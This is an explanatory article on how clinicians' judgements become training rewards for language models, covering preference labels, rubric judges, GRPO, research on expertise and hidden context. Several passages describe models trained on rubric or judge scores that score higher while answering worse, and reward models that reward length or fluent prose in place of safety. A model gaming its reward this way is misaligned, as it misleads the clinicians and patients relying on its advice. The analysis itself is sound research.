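# Beyond a single reward score: training AI on expert judgement in medicine and other high-stakes fields

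## How an expert's judgement becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's opinions of their output. Developers use it for tasks where people can recognise a good result but nobody can write down a rule for one. In medicine, law and other professional fields, practitioners' opinions count most. The training algorithm usually receives these opinions as a single number for each answer, called a scalar reward. A doctor judging a piece of medical advice may consider its accuracy, urgency, tone and suitability for the patient, and critics of the method doubt that one number can represent all of these.

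The doubt matters in practice because so many people now ask language models medical questions. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI attributes better answers partly to physician-led evaluation, and also describes "dedicated training" for the models behind those conversations.

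### The training pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. Next, the model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a person marks the best one. Each mark is a preference label, and a second network, the reward model, learns from many of these labels to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because the theory treats it as a rule for choosing what to do next.

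Most reward models rest on a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same question, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. During training, the reward model scores both answers in a pair, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's choice. The penalty is 0.31 for a probability of 0.73 and 1.31 for a probability of 0.27. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added final layer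 that outputs one number. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the preference pairs.

Many recent medical projects use a judge in place of a reward model, or alongside one. A judge is a language model that grades answers against written criteria, often a weighted list called a rubric. Judges are attractive because clinicians cannot read text as fast as AI systems produce it. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that one vendor's documentation system alone drafts notes for more than a million clinical encounters a week. A modest set of clinicians' judgements can calibrate a judge that then grades thousands of cases. But training on the judge's scores risks making the errors it overlooks more common. For clinical models trained this way, Abou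 Mrad and colleagues found no prospective comparison of judge-made and clinician-made labels on independent clinical measures.

Whatever produces the rewards, an algorithm has to turn them into changes in the policy. Much of the medical work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

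advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.26, so the advantages are about +1.16, +0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. The update raises the probability of the words in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with limits on how far the policy may move. An answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group, so doubling all four rewards, or adding the same amount to each, would not change the advantages.

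### A constructed case

An invented example makes it easier to follow a judgement through this machinery. A man of 62 tells a health assistant that he has had indigestion and a tight jaw since climbing stairs an hour ago. Answer A tells him to call an ambulance and says little else. Answer B covers reflux, antacids and diet, and mentions danger in its last line. An expert scores both from 0 to 1 on four attributes, that is, dimensions of quality that apply across many different answers:

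| | Urgency | Accuracy | Completeness | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The numbers and the assumption that these symptoms call for an ambulance are illustrative. But answers like B also occur in real training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models trained on rubric scores, reproduces a response to an emergency in which the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

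### Where the judgement can shrink

**What the expert is asked.** If an expert is asked only which of two answers is better, the record shows their choice but not their reasons. They may have chosen A because of how it handled urgency, even though B was fuller and clearer, but the record includes neither judgement. Some interfaces offer a scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, which captures the strength of the preference but still omits the reason.

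Other workplaces collect much more. 第一财经's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026), a Chinese news feature on doctors who left jobs in medical AI, includes the account of a neurosurgery graduate who spent two months rating an internet company's health assistant. Raters scored conversations on accuracy, language, control of risk and user experience, with 0 as the baseline. Two raters had to agree on every conversation before a team leader checked it. Raters also wrote suggestions for the product and algorithm teams.

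Under that scheme, a model earned a 0 if it responded to a photograph of a serious injury only by telling the user to go to hospital at once. To earn a positive mark, it also had to give first-aid steps and some reassurance. Answer A might have scored no higher. The raters also held back full marks because the team leader returned work that contained too many. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a score can reflect workplace habits as well as medical opinion.

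A graded opinion may lose more detail before any model learns from it. Lambert describes an early project in which raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the developers kept only which answer won. The standard reward model then gives each answer one number. From the label "A over B", it learns to make r(A) higher than r(B), and the gap between them can't record urgency and completeness separately. Lambert writes that modelling preferences at best "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function".

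A reward model can also be trained on a separate preference for each criterion. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this, so a pair of answers with ten applicable criteria became ten training examples. Such a model could learn that one answer is better on urgency and the other on completeness. The experts' judgement reached the labels partly through language models. One model drafted the criteria, and medical professionals corrected them in batches of 500. A second model then decided which answers met which criteria, and its decisions matched the experts' 93.2% of the time.

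**How the scores are combined.** If the algorithm expects one reward, it needs a rule for combining, or aggregating, the separate scores. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) writes the verdicts on a rubric as a vector, a list with one entry per criterion, and notes that existing methods usually reduce it to a weighted average. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains a model in simulated clinical encounters, combines 26 graded sub-scales and 8 safety flags into one reward between −3 and 3. The judge can also do the combining. In one stage of training described in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the judge considered the whole rubric and gave a single overall score, so no explicit formula shows how much each criterion counted.

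For the man with the tight jaw, the aggregation rule matters a great deal, because a plain average puts B ahead, 0.75 to 0.675. The record includes the urgency the expert noticed, but averaging loses it. This is why *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats choosing the criteria and choosing how to combine their scores as separate decisions.

GRPO computes one advantage per answer, and this step can erase differences that earlier steps preserved. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns a total of 0 and the other 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, so an answer that meets both requirements gets no more credit than one that meets only one. With only two answers in a group, any gap in reward, however small, produces these same two numbers.

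Liu and colleagues instead apply the group formula to each reward separately and then add the results. Totals of 0 and 2 then yield −1.41 and +1.41. They also adjust the results across the whole batch to keep the scale steady. Each answer still ends up with one number, but that number reflects distinctions the ordinary method discards. They tested the method on tool use, mathematics and coding, where programs can check much of the work, so their results do not establish how it would perform on doctors' opinions.

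Ties cause a related problem. When every answer in a group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a study of open-ended medical questions, found that exact ties in reward rose from 2.80% in the first pass through the training data to 7.73% in the third, when 85.2% of the ties were at a reward of 1.0. In one example, two answers had the same reward and the same result on every criterion, yet a direct comparison revealed a calculation error. Adding up the scores differently could not have separated these answers, because the criteria had missed the error.

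A method can keep scores separate at one stage and combine them into a single number, or scalar, at the next. Geng and colleagues score proficiency, a bonus for excellence and safety violations separately, then use a formula to combine them into one reward for GRPO. Lan and colleagues avoid a fixed weighting across dimensions by training on one dimension at a time, for instance completeness and then accuracy. Within each round, they still combine that dimension's criteria into a weighted average, so the update still uses one number per answer. Their subtitle, *Beyond the Scalarization Strategy*, is therefore accurate only for the weighting across dimensions.

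### The argument against the single number

Complaints about scalar rewards are common in this literature. In *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) the charge is that traditional reward models compress complex preferences into one value, and that the resulting lack of interpretability often makes them inadequate for high-risk uses such as medicine. Geng and colleagues use the term "scalar conflation" for rewards that obscure the reason behind a preference. Such remarks tend to be brief. Written out in full, the case for replacing the single number needs five premises:

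1. Expert judgement has several dimensions and depends on context.
2. A single label or score drops part of that judgement.
3. The dropped part matters to the people whom the answers affect.
4. Other formats can record it.
5. Training can use what those formats record.

The second premise is hard to dispute for a single label, because nobody could tell from "A won" that urgency was the reason. It is more disputable for a large collection of labels. A reward model is trained on the text of each question and answer, so if experts keep preferring short, urgent replies to alarming symptoms, the model may learn that pattern even though no expert stated it. Geng and colleagues consider this an inefficient way to learn about clinical errors, which are varied and individually rare, and they warn that a model may come to treat fluent prose as safe advice. Their objection is partly about the number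 of labels, and more labels might in principle answer it.

On the third premise, there is evidence that a deployed system has handled urgency badly. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported on a *Nature Medicine* study of February 2026 in which ChatGPT Health failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians thought required it. In June OpenAI announced improvements in recognising when urgent care may be needed. But the study examined a finished product, so the poor result could have many causes besides the form of the reward. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite two more relevant experiments, in which models trained on rubric scores did worse on an independent check of their answers, though neither experiment measured harm to patients.

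The fourth premise has some support in ordinary practice, because the raters in the Chinese account were already scoring four dimensions and writing comments. How widely the premise holds depends on whether experts can put the relevant part of their judgement into words.

The fifth premise is compatible with GRPO, even though GRPO ends with one number per answer, because designers choose how to calculate that number. They could make urgency decisive for a man with a tight jaw and almost irrelevant for someone asking about vitamins. A fair trial would count against the premise if experts spent the same amount of time on richer feedback as on plain comparisons, and the models trained on the richer feedback gave no better advice.

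## What expert judgement contains and how much can be written down

The case against a single reward score assumes that expert judgement has several dimensions and depends on context. Psychological research on expertise supports this assumption only in part. Experienced clinicians notice things that they struggle to explain, but when they use what they notice to make a prediction, a simple formula using a few of the same facts often does as well or better.

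### Intuition as recognition

A doctor who hears about the 62-year-old man with indigestion and a tight jaw may think of a heart attack before consciously weighing anything. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains this kind of intuition using Herbert Simon's definition, "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue brings to mind a pattern learned from earlier cases, and the answer comes with it. A nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as someone who sees that a friend is tired.

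Explicit reasoning is slower than recognition, and the person doing it can usually follow its steps. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) describes diagnosis as recognising a possible disease, then reasoning deliberately about whether the other findings fit. Guideline knowledge is already written down, so if a guideline lists jaw pain as a warning sign, a developer can use it without asking a doctor.

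Confidence is a feeling of being right, and people easily mistake it for intuition. Kahneman once interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet his feeling of certainty did not fade. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people have no inner signal that separates their good intuitions from their bad ones. How sure doctors say they are on a rating form is therefore weak evidence of whether they are right.

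The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people can use but cannot fully state. "We can know more than we can tell," Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). For example, people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi described how police partly overcame this problem by giving witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features to assemble into a fair likeness. The witnesses still couldn't explain how they matched a remembered nose to a pictured one. Similarly, a rubric helps doctors report what they noticed, but not explain how they noticed it.

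It may be possible to write down tacit knowledge. Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition must rest on valid cues, and that someone could in principle specify those cues even if the expert can't.

### Illness scripts and case specificity

An influential proposal in medical education research is that doctors remember a disease as an illness script, a mental outline of how the disease arises and what it looks like. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* divides a script into the enabling conditions that make the disease more or less likely, the fault in the body, and the consequences a clinician can observe. For a heart attack, these might be the patient's age and smoking, a blocked artery, and discomfort in the chest or jaw.

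*Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* gives the example of a young woman who clutches the left side of her head and says her headache "started slowly". These details immediately bring a physician's migraine script to mind. Another physician's script would differ somewhat, because each physician learns from different teaching and patients.

A script should be fairly easy to turn into a list of expected findings. But Schmidt and Mamede also report some support for rival proposals, including the idea that doctors compare a new patient with particular patients they remember. They think several kinds of memory probably coexist. Memories of particular patients would be harder to turn into general rules.

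In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and colleagues looked for a reasoning method that set expert doctors apart. They watched doctors and students think aloud while interviewing people trained to play patients. Both groups formed a few hypotheses early and then gathered information to test them, so the method did not explain the experts' success; the experts had better hypotheses. Elstein's group also found that a person's performance on one case did not predict their performance on another, and later researchers found the same even within a single specialty. The overview *Clinical Reasoning* calls this the field's most reproducible result and adds that performance is inconsistent even across cases with the same diagnosis.

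Case specificity is good evidence that expert judgement depends on context. It also makes raters hard to screen for projects that collect such judgements. A cardiologist who rates one answer about chest pain well may misjudge the next, so a short entrance test is a poor predictor of a rater's reliability over thousands of answers.

### When intuition deserves trust

Although Kahneman had spent his career demonstrating errors of intuition and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. Cues in the environment must have a stable relationship with what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

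Nurses who look for infection in newborns in intensive care meet both conditions. A developing infection produces early signs, the nurses see many sick babies, and blood tests soon confirm or contradict their suspicions. In one study, nurses could detect life-threatening infections before the tests came back positive.

A psychotherapist's forecast of how a patient will be doing years later fails at least the second condition. Therapists may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback on long-term failures as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They call this mixture of skill at some tasks and little skill at others within one profession "fractionated expertise", and they believe it is the norm.

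Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century physician believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions seemed accurate.

Rating AI answers looks like a poor way to practise judgement by this standard. A doctor who scores a chatbot's advice will rarely learn what was wrong with the user or what the user did next. The doctor may bring skill from the clinic, but rating does little to test or improve it. The raters in the Chinese news account got feedback only from their team leader. They could use it to learn what the team leader wanted, which may have had little to do with patients.

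### Clinicians against simple formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) began a long argument about the value of clinical intuition. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though the clinicians had more information.

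Later evidence showed the same pattern. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and neither had an advantage in 65. Some of the formulas' largest leads were in diagnosing throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders and in predicting suicide attempts.

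The formulas don't have to be sophisticated. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, discusses linear models, which multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is a cue converted to a common scale, and each w is its weight. A "proper" model uses the weights that best predict the outcome in past data. An "improper" model uses cruder weights, such as an expert's guesses or equal weights for every cue.

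Dawes compared these methods on psychology students at the University of Oregon, whose teachers rated them some time into the course. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated at 0.19 with the teachers' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A proper model using a test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. Weighting the same three cues equally gave 0.48. Only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that Dawes could use, so the committee's figure is imprecise.

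Equal weights can beat fitted ones because a model fitted to few cases picks up chance patterns. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they become the better choice.

People find it hard to combine facts that come on different scales. In Dawes's example, one applicant has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants' test scores run from about 500 to 800 and their grades from 3.0 to 4.0. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 gives the first applicant a total of 0.83 + 0.30 = 1.13 and the second 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30. Few people on a committee would do this calculation in their heads, or do it the same way every time.

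Inconsistency alone makes human judges considerably less accurate. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality test profiles. He then built a linear model of each clinician's judgements. For 26 of the 29, the model was more accurate than the clinician it imitated, presumably because it applied the clinician's habits without the day-to-day variation.

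Preparing the cues differently can change whether a model built from an expert's judgements beats the expert. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict bankruptcies from financial ratios. They classified 74% of firms correctly, against 72% for the models built from their judgements. When Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models beat the officers they were built from.

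Kahneman and Klein accept these results but dispute the usual conclusion that clinicians are inept. Most of the tasks in the meta-analysis involved weak, noisy cues, and the formulas also made many mistakes. Kahneman and Klein know of nothing in this literature that clearly shows clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula used. They expect people to find strong cues when those cues exist and feedback is good.

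### Keeping the cues or keeping the verdict

In a study of Hodgkin's disease by Hillel Einhorn (1972), which Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded specific features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that used the features the doctors had coded did predict survival. Dawes's explanation is that people, and especially experts, "are much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it".

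If that is right, a bare preference label keeps only the expert's overall verdict, which may be less reliable than the observations behind it. A developer who kept the observations and combined them by formula might lose very little. This strengthens the case for collecting richer feedback. But it weakens the complaint that adding up scores destroys a subtle professional synthesis, since in many of these studies the synthesis was the least accurate part of the expert's work.

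The argument has limits. Einhorn could check the doctors' judgements against patients' survival, but often no later event shows how good medical advice was. Dawes thought that equal weights could still be useful without a measurable outcome, as long as people knew the direction in which each cue pointed.

Linear models work well when a higher value on one cue always shifts the judgement in the same direction, whatever the other cues are, a requirement related to the independence conditions of additive utility theory. Completeness in a medical answer may not meet this requirement. More detail helps someone asking about vitamins, but it could delay the man with the tight jaw in reaching the instruction to call an ambulance. Experts can also realise that a case fits no familiar pattern and deliberately search for the cause, which a fixed formula cannot do.

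Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, modelled physicians' judgements of AI in a similar way to Goldberg. They collected analyses of nine clinical cases from doctors and language models, and 37 physicians scored each analysis on several dimensions and ranked the analyses overall. Xu and colleagues used the relationship between the scores and rankings to calculate how capable each language model seemed to physicians. Such a model can show what physicians value but not whether they are right to value it, because its target is the physicians' own ranking. Goldberg, by contrast, had an independent diagnosis for each patient.

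### Drawing out what experts notice

If the cues are the valuable part, researchers have to identify them, and asking experts directly often fails. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers can't expect people to explain accurately why they made a decision. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for getting round this problem. The interviewer takes the expert through a specific case and asks what they noticed, what they compared it with and what would have changed their mind. The researcher then infers the cues from these answers instead of accepting the expert's general theory of how they make decisions.

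The best-known example involves the nurses who could spot infections in babies early. In a study published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter first asked the nurses how they did it, and they could not explain. When asked about particular babies, the nurses described a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a checklist borrowed from adult medicine would have been misleading. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and wrote a training programme for new staff.

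This is strong evidence that people can write down at least some tacit knowledge. It is less clear how much of the skill the written version contains. Kahneman and Klein report that the programme spread widely, but they give no figures for how well its trainees later detected infections.

### From interviews to an automated judge

The company Forum AI has tried to use such interviews to build AI judges. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) hope to apply the method to healthcare, defence and finance, but in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* they tested it on how AI systems report the news. All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, so they have an interest in the method's success.

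The company conducted several hundred hours of interviews across different fields, drawing on cognitive task analysis. Senior experts looked at the same AI-generated answers and explained their reasoning, while interviewers asked about cues, comparisons and counterfactuals. A small internal group then turned the transcripts into written standards, each with a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons, and revised them until outside experts could apply them consistently. Next, a largely separate group of experts used the standards to label AI answers, and a senior expert settled disagreements. Finally, engineers adjusted an automated judge to reproduce those labels, keeping the standards fixed so that nobody could change the definitions to suit the judge.

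Under the standard for source quality, the rater sorts each citation into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. A formula from the expert panel converts the results into a score from 0 to 100.

The experts settled on a flowchart for judging neutrality. The rater first decides what kind of request the user made and then applies the rules for that kind. An answer that argues one side is acceptable if the user asked for an argument, but could fail if the user asked an open question. The flowchart is an example of a written standard that takes context into account.

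Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. The minimum acceptable score was 0.67. On test items not used to calibrate the judge, two experts reached 0.83 for the type of source, 0.69 for state control and 0.72 for neutrality. They reached 0.65, below the minimum, on whether a non-neutral answer leaned left or right.

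The judge's F1 scores against the experts' final labels were 0.81 for source type, 0.97 for state control and 0.86 for neutrality. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that the judge finds. The source-type score gives more weight to common types, and it falls to 0.75 if all six types count equally.

Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their source-quality judge, which was built with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to two systems that had no expert guidance. For these, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each received a short description of the task and some examples, wrote a rubric and revised it once.

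| Agreement with experts | Claude Code with expert guidance | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking individual sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting problematic sources (chance-corrected agreement) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score (lower is better) | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

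The gaps are large, but the comparison favoured the guided judge. The experts counted a source as problematic if it fell into certain categories, such as commercial content and informal sources, and the unguided agents did not have that definition. The guided judge was also calibrated against about 230 labelled citations, so we cannot tell how much of its lead came from the experts' reasoning and how much from their labels. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering alone cannot close the gap, but one round of revision is a weak test of that. Even the guided judge correlated only modestly with the experts on whole answers.

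The agreement figures are also limited as evidence about tacit knowledge. Both experts were applying the written standards, so a high alpha means the standards were clear enough for two people to use in the same way. If the interviews had missed something important, both experts could have left it out and still agreed. A more direct test would ask experts to judge answers without the standards, then check how often the standards led to the same conclusion and, where they differed, what the experts had seen.

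## What a single preference label leaves out

A single preference label omits the expert's reasons, but a large collection of labels can often reveal them. Labels are much less useful for showing how much was at stake, and they can mislead when the right answer depends on facts the reward model never receives.

### One bit at most

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two answers therefore carries at most one bit, a limit that *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses to work out how many comparisons a learner needs. If the expert prefers answer A with probability p, the average information in the label is

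H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit when p is 0.5 and only 0.47 when p is 0.9, because a predictable choice tells us less.

An expert who marks an answer on k yes-or-no criteria can supply up to k bits of information. Ten criteria allow 1,024 patterns of verdicts, whereas a comparison has two outcomes. The expert supplies fewer bits when criteria overlap. For example, once the expert has marked that an answer opens with "call an ambulance", a second criterion about giving the warning early adds almost nothing.

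The number of bits doesn't show whether the information is useful. Ten criteria about spelling and layout could carry more bits than one about emergencies. A rater who picks at random produces labels that carry a full bit each but contain no information about quality.

### One label, several explanations

The expert in the constructed case preferred answer A because it told the man with the tight jaw to call an ambulance. But A was also shorter and blunter than B, and it did not mention antacids. A reward model that learned "shorter is better" would predict this label just as well as one that learned "put emergencies first". The first model would then wrongly reward a short answer when someone with newly diagnosed diabetes needed a full explanation.

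Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe the same problem in robotics. In their example, a robot arm has to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red box. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly by using colour, and then favour a small red box over a large blue one.

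Length and style are common false clues in text, according to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026). An experiment in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows that a false clue can fail on new cases. The task was to find the odd one out among five foods, four of them from the same category. A reward model trained on labels for only one category, such as fruit, could succeed there by favouring anything that was not fruit. On other categories, it often did no better than the 20% accuracy expected from guessing.

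### When more labels settle the matter

Defenders of simple comparisons can reply that nobody trains a reward model on one label. Suppose the reward depends on two attributes:

r = w₁ × urgency + w₂ × brevity

If the more urgent answer is always shorter by a matching amount, the developer can learn only the sum w₁ + w₂ from the labels. The developer can fix this by adding pairs in which a long answer opens with advice to call an ambulance and a short one recommends antacids. If experts keep choosing the long answer, brevity cannot explain their choice. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives readable principles from existing preference labels, so developers can sometimes recover likely reasons without asking the raters.

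This reply holds when the cases are varied enough, but dangerous cases may be too rare to provide the necessary pairs. In the test set that Geng and colleagues built, only 230 of 5,505 criterion-level comparisons (about 4%) concern safety. Experts are also scarce and expensive. *Quark Medical Alignment* needed raters with medical qualifications, who saw no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs.

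A near-even split between raters is also hard to interpret. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Two pieces of medical advice may look equally good until someone checks a drug interaction. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing A are

log(P(A) / P(B)) = η + βΔ

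Here Δ is the difference in quality that a careful expert would see, β is how much attention the rater gives to it, and η is a habit such as favouring the first answer. The labels reveal only the total. With no habit, a total of 0.2 could mean full attention to a small difference (β = 1, Δ = 0.2) or almost no attention to a much larger one (β = 0.02, Δ = 10). Xing proves that a developer can't distinguish these cases by collecting more labels of the same kind without knowing something else about how attention varies.

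Identifying the better of two answers takes more labels when raters pay less attention, even if their level of attention is known. By Xing's formula, keeping the chance of error to at most 5% takes at least 4 labels when βΔ is 1, and at least 325 when it is 0.1. These are mathematical limits, and Xing did not measure the attention of medical raters, but they suggest that giving a few experts more time could be more useful than hiring many hurried ones.

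### How much better

A plain comparison also leaves out the strength of the preference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two models tested on three questions. The first corrects a dangerous medical error on one question, an improvement worth 100 units. The second has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. The second wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far more valuable.

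The Bradley–Terry formula infers how strongly people prefer one answer to another from how often they choose it. It can therefore wrongly assign the same gap in reward to a spelling mistake as to dangerous advice, because nearly everyone would prefer the answer without the flaw in either case. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that learns only from such choices can always find the best model. Their proof uses two sets of preferences that agree on every pair of answers but disagree about which questions matter more. The labels are identical, so any method must return the same model for both.

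Whitfill and Slocum then asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The raters reported that naming an amount made each comparison take 6% to 10% longer. On new examples, a model trained on the amounts produced the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for a model trained on plain choices. When Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to the comparisons that raters valued most, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on amounts did worse on questions of style. This is some evidence that recording the strength of a preference helps a model learn what matters most to raters, although the raters never spent real money and the conversations were general rather than medical.

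Many projects use a scale from "slightly better" to "significantly better" instead. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe several ways to train on these grades. One subtracts a margin m from the difference in reward, so that the penalty becomes

−log σ(r(A) − r(B) − m)

With no margin, the loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 point higher. With a margin of 3 for "significantly better", the same lead gives a loss of 2.13, which pushes the reward model to separate the two scores further. Developers usually choose the margins by hand, but Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data. *Quark Medical Alignment* also distinguishes "clearly better" from "slightly better".

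Asking raters how strong their preference is may add little. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (*ResponseRank*, 2025) tried several signals of preference strength on a set of general preference labels. Using the raters' choice between "slight" and "clear" improved the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four raters of each pair improved it by 3.0 points. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that self-reports are noisy and that too few comparisons had different grades.

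Even an accurate measure of strength would still leave out the expert's reasons.

### Facts the reward model never receives

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be a patient's history, the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. In the paper's example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to say less about a grant for low-income students, even though the few who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

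In an invented medical case, a user reports a headache. The doctors rating the replies can see the user's medical record, but the reward model receives only the message. In 70% of cases, the record is unremarkable and reassurance is 1 unit better than sending the person for an urgent examination. In the other 30%, the record shows blood thinners and a recent fall, and reassurance is disastrous, at −10.

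Doctors would prefer reassurance in 70% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these labels scores reassurance higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. But reassurance has an average benefit of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3. If the disaster counted as −1,000, the average would fall to −299.3 and the labels would stay the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When a standard reward model learns from pooled comparisons with hidden context, and every pair of answers is equally likely to appear, it ranks the answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that, in effect, scores each option by its average chance of beating another:

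Borda count of a = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The difference is clearer with a third answer, which starts with questions about medicines and recent injuries before giving the right advice. Suppose the delay reduces the answer's value by 0.2 units.

| | Benefit in 70% of cases | Benefit in 30% of cases | Average benefit | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure | 1 | −10 | −2.3 | 70% |
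| Ask first | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Send for urgent examination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

Reassurance has the highest reward, even though asking first has the highest average benefit. A doctor who can already see the record has little reason to value the question, so training on these labels discourages the model from asking for the information it lacks. *Quark Medical Alignment* says a medical model must recognise when information is missing and ask for it.

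The ranking can be wrong even if the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three answers, where A is best and C is worst. In one version, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. A's average chance of winning against the other two is 60% and B's is 64%, so the reward model puts B first.

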